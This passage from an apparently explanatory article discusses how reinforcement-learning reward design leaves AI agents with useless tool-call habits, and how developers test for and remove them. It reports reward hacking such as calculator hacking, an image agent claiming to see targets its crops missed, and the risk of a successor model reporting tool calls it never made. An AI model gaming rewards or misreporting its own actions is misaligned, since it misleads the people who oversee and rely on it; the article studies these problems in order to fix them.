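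| The answer changes on a rerun with the same search result | 15 | 9 |
| The answer changes when the result comes from another question | 18 | 41 |
| The agent is right only with the tool | 1 | 11 |
| The agent is right only without the tool | 6 | 2 |

The first row is a control, needed because an agent chooses its words partly at random and some answers change even when nothing else does. Replacing the search result changed 6% of the arithmetic answers, compared with 5% on the reruns. That one-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the search results probably affect no more than about 5% of these answers. On the rule questions the difference is 32 points, and many of those searches clearly influence the answer.

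The developers should try more than one kind of replacement, because an agent may easily recognize and discard an unrelated page. They could instead change the daily meal allowance on the correct page from $60 to $75. If the agent still uses $60, it has ignored the page. This version also imitates a real risk, because an agent that remembers the rule doesn't need to search for it until the company changes it.

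The last two rows come from removing the tool. Over all 400 questions, the tool corrects 12 answers and spoils 8, a net gain of one percentage point with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. This total alone could lead someone to delete a tool that seems to help on the rule questions, where it corrects 11 answers and spoils 2. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the tool made no difference. On the arithmetic questions, it corrects 1 and spoils 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The searches therefore look unnecessary for arithmetic, but the results do not establish that they do harm.

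Another version lets the agent search but returns only a notice that no result is available. If the agent does better with the notice than without the tool, writing the query may itself help, as Shao and colleagues proposed for writing cropping code.

### Making calls costly and changing the setting

The developers can test whether the agent searches because a search is useful by limiting its searches. They show it 100 batches of four questions and allow one search per batch. Each batch has one rule question and three arithmetic questions in random order. An agent that chose at random would use its search on the rule question about 25 times, give or take 8. A count of 31 would therefore be little evidence that the agent can tell when a search is useful, while a count of 80 would be strong evidence.

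This test resembles the one in which rats had lost their taste for the pellets they were working for. Just as the experimenter has to confirm that a rat no longer wants the food, the developers have to confirm that the agent can follow a limit at all, perhaps by restricting the number of sentences in its answers. An agent that ignores every limit may have a general problem with instructions rather than a search habit.

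The developers then retrain the agent and repeat the tests in several settings. Suppose it now searches on 9 of the 300 arithmetic questions, but on 84 of them when the developers restore the instructions from the bonus stage. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the instructions affect how often the agent searches. This does not yet show that an old habit has returned, because those instructions might encourage any agent to search.

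The developers compare the first agent with a second one that had the same training except for the bonus. If the second agent searches on 80 of the questions under the old instructions, the instructions explain the result. If it searches on 10, the early bonus is the better explanation. Even then, the developers have compared only one training run of each kind. Testing these two agents on more questions would make the measurements more precise, but the developers would need more training runs to learn how much such agents differ by chance.

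### How many attempts are enough

The counts above describe groups of questions. Deciding whether a tool helps on a particular question requires letting the agent attempt it repeatedly. In *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) compared four continuations with a tool's result to four without it, all from the same point in the model's reasoning. They counted the tool as helpful if it raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, for example from one success in four to three in four, and as harmful if it lowered the rate by that much.

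A control comparison, in which the model received no tool result in either branch, wrongly labeled 2.3% of cases as helpful or harmful. With real tool results, 53% of cases received one of those labels, so most of the labels cannot be due to chance.

The 2.3% is an average, and some questions are much more prone to error. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of what the tool returns, two sets of four attempts will differ by at least two successes about 29% of the time. With 20 attempts in each set, they will differ by at least ten successes only about 0.2% of the time. Four attempts may be enough to sort a training set roughly, but they are too few to judge a single question.

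Detecting rare habits requires far larger samples. If a retrained agent makes no useless searches on 300 questions, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If a habit were as rare as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, testers would need about 28,000 replies to expect ten examples. Deployment simulation can supply that many realistic conversations, though it badly underestimated how often calculator hacking occurs.

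### Charging for calls

The most direct remedy is to reduce the reward for unnecessary calls, but a rule meant to do this can also remove the useful ones. The developers of *S1-VL* originally used this reward for their scientific image agent:

0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

A rollout with at most one tool call earned full marks for efficiency, and each further call lowered the score. The consistency score depended on whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the agent had cropped the image, whether the crop contained the necessary evidence. The first call did not reduce the efficiency score, but it added a check that the agent might fail. Answering directly avoided that risk, and the agent stopped using tools.

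In the repaired rule, the efficiency score is zero with no calls, highest with one call, and then declines to zero at eight calls. The developers also halved the weight on efficiency to 0.1 and used the other 0.1 as a bonus for calling a tool at least once. If the answer is right and the consistency score is perfect, the total reward is 0.8 with no calls, 1.0 with one, about 0.995 with two and 0.9 with eight, so making eight useless calls gets a higher reward than making none.

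The repair rewarded a tool call on every question, whether or not the question needed one, which ended the model's avoidance of the tool. The final stage of training, which used this rule, raised accuracy on HR-Bench 4K from 86.4% to 91.4%. That gain is evidence that the training stage as a whole helped, but it doesn't show that the individual image crops affected the answers.

Other rules compare an agent's calls with an estimate of how many the question requires. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO, a 2025 method that penalizes tool use to reduce redundant calls while keeping answers correct. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC-PO's standard is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout in the group, which drifts as the policy changes. If the correct rollouts contain one, two and four searches, the standard is one. An agent that always makes one useless search meets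 this standard every time, so the rule cannot remove that search.

*LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far and penalizes extra ones only on questions the model can answer from memory. Once the agent has answered such a question correctly without searching, that minimum stays at zero. *AdaTIR* (2026) also limits the penalty to easy questions. It judges difficulty by how many rollouts in the group are correct, and it penalizes only correct answers, so an agent can't increase its reward by skipping a necessary search and giving a wrong answer.

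*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Counting calls is not enough to detect this problem. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), an image agent's calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The developers interpret the decline as a sign that the agent had become selective, but the average would also fall if the agent had stopped making useful calls.

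### Waiting before imposing a penalty

The search agent in *SAAS* learns to search before it faces any penalty for searching. In an earlier attempt with a fixed penalty from the start, the agent's searches fell sharply, its accuracy was lower than with a reward for answers alone, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed rule also could not adjust as the model learned to answer more questions without searching, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

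In the first stage of the improved method, the reward depends only on the answer. When accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, the developers begin a second stage, in which the agent attempts each question both with and without access to the search tool. These attempts determine the penalty for a fully correct answer.

| Result of the attempts | Searches that reduce the reward |
|---|---|
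| At least two are right without search | All of them |
| None is right without search, but some are right with it | Those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
| Anything else | None |

A 3-billion-parameter model went from about 2.0 searches per question to below 1.0 during the second stage of training, with only a small, temporary drop in answer quality. This is close to an ideal experiment on a leftover habit, because the searching developed under one reward and declined under another.

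Across seven test sets, the finished model averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. When the developers applied the penalty from the start, the model averaged 0.95 searches per question, but its accuracy fell to 40.9%. Accuracy was also lower, at 42.8%, when they decided before training which questions needed a search and never updated those decisions.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter model are more mixed. The *SAAS* model made 0.97 searches per question, compared with 2.19 for HiPRAG, a rival method that rewards useful steps, but it was slightly less accurate (48.7% versus 49.8%). It also still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory.

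The way *SAAS* computes advantages may explain some of the unnecessary searches that remain. It compares attempts with access to the search tool only with one another, and does the same for attempts without access. So the penalty has no effect if every attempt with access contains one unnecessary search. The successful attempts without access cannot correct the habit because they are in a separate group.

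### Changing the questions

A developer can also choose training questions on which useful and useless tool calls lead to different answers. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit found DeepEyes reporting objects in black images, combined such questions with a reward for answering without the tool.

The researchers first stored the location of the evidence for each question. During training, they compared the current model's accuracy with only the whole image and with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if the crop raised accuracy by at least a set amount. Because they supplied the crop, the comparison did not depend on how well the model could choose where to zoom.

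Correct answers without a tool call earned the additional reward, but only when the group was accurate enough overall and enough of its rollouts had succeeded without the tool. This encouraged the model to answer directly when it could, and also gave the researchers a better estimate of what it could see without zooming.

The finished agent was right 94.5% of the time about whether a crop showed the target. The table shows the results with parts of the method left out.

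| Version | Recognition of the target | Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 77.3% |
| No reward for tool-free answers | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Neither that reward nor question selection | 91.9% | 71.9% |
| No worked examples before reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement in recognition evidently depended on just 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed the model how to recover after a crop missed its target. Question selection and the reward for tool-free answers contributed more to accuracy on very large images. On HR-Bench 8K, the finished agent scored 77.3% with its tool and 71.5% without it, so zooming helped. But when its own crop missed the target, it still claimed to see the target 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for random crops.

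The two parts of the method also balanced each other. When the researchers rewarded tool-free answers without selecting the questions, tool use fell below 1% by step 24. The reward had the same effect as a penalty for calling the tool, so to keep using the tool, the model needed enough questions on which the benefit of a call outweighed that penalty.

Cui and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, with no reward for calling or avoiding a tool. They sorted the questions with the test of four attempts each way and controlled the mixture. The table shows how the mixture at the start of reinforcement learning affected the finished agent, with results averaged over three training runs.

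| Starting mixture | Share of test questions with a call | Average accuracy on perception tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| No questions on which tools help | 1.2% | 76.6% |
| Four times the weight on questions where tools help | 98.1% | 81.2% |
| No questions on which tools do harm | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Four times the weight on questions where tools do harm | 6.9% | 77.3% |

Questions on which tools do harm seem essential for limiting tool calls. On those questions, rollouts with a call fail more often than rollouts without one, so an ordinary outcome reward discourages calling. Removing the questions nearly doubled the call rate, even with no bonus for tool use. During reinforcement learning with the standard mixture, the tools' effect on accuracy in a text-reading test went from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 4.4.

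For an agent with a useless habit, changing the training questions is probably safer than penalizing all tool calls, because the agent is still rewarded for every call that produces a right answer. It may not remove calls that neither help nor harm, since a reward based only on correctness treats them the same as direct answers. A small penalty for calls on easy questions could discourage these. Rewarding better use of evidence is another option, but Proof-of-Use shows how such a reward can itself encourage needless searches.

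### Keeping the useful calls

Developers should judge a remedy separately on questions that need the tool and questions that do not. The travel agent's developers want it to stop searching on arithmetic questions but still use the tool to correct about 11 of the 100 rule answers. They cannot tell from the average number of searches whether both have happened.

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model kept calling tools frequently after the reward for doing so had ended, which may be a leftover habit. On rotated and flipped documents, where turning the image upright is plainly useful, it scored 14.7 points higher than the same model trained only for correct answers. On a test about tables, it scored 0.4 points lower. Cutting calls everywhere could sacrifice the gain on documents, so the table questions are a better place to look for useless calls.

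Developers would still have to test those calls individually, because the two models differed in more than how many calls they made. In the rewarded first stage, one of them had also learned where to zoom and how to rotate an image.

### Passing a habit to the next model

An agent can have a leftover habit that its own training never rewarded, for example because it learned the habit from an earlier model's outputs. According to Forethought's essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, companies often add a model's successful answers and reasoning to the training data for its successor.

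Selecting correct answers as training examples does not filter out useless calls. If an older agent searched in 95% of its correct answers to arithmetic questions, 95% of the examples will contain a search. The new agent will learn to search by imitation, and an outcome reward may not remove the habit because the answers are right either way. The new agent's rewards would not explain the habit, so developers would have to trace the examples back to the older agent and its bonus.

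The goblins may have spread this way. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI identified the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. To separate the two explanations, one could train two copies of a model with the same rewards and remove the affected examples from one copy's data.

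OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. Useless tool calls are harder to filter, because a search that contributed nothing can look exactly like one that supplied the answer. *S1-VL* looked for examples in which the image operations had added little, removed the operations and the resulting images, and kept the reasoning as an example of answering without tools. Without this step, the model called its tool more often on questions that did not need it. Its accuracy fell from 58.4% to 51.4% on a medical test and from 42.5% to 34.7% on a galaxy classification test.

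If editing removes a zoom call from a training example but leaves in the statement that the model zoomed in, a successor model trained on that example will learn to report calls it never made.

Cui and colleagues built their examples around the new model's own mistakes instead of copying an older agent's calls. They included a tool call when its result had turned the model's failure into a success, and a direct answer when the call was unnecessary or harmful. A larger model then checked the examples with calls. In about 12% of them, the new model had misread or underused what the tool returned, so the larger model rewrote the reasoning after the result.

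Filtering may not catch everything. Forethought cites experiments in which one model passed an attitude to another even though the researchers had tried to remove every example that expressed it. In the same essay, Forethought still expects narrow, easily noticed behaviors to be fairly easy to change with examples of the opposite behavior. This is a judgment, not an experimental result, but it seems reasonable for useless tool calls, as long as someone has tested for them.
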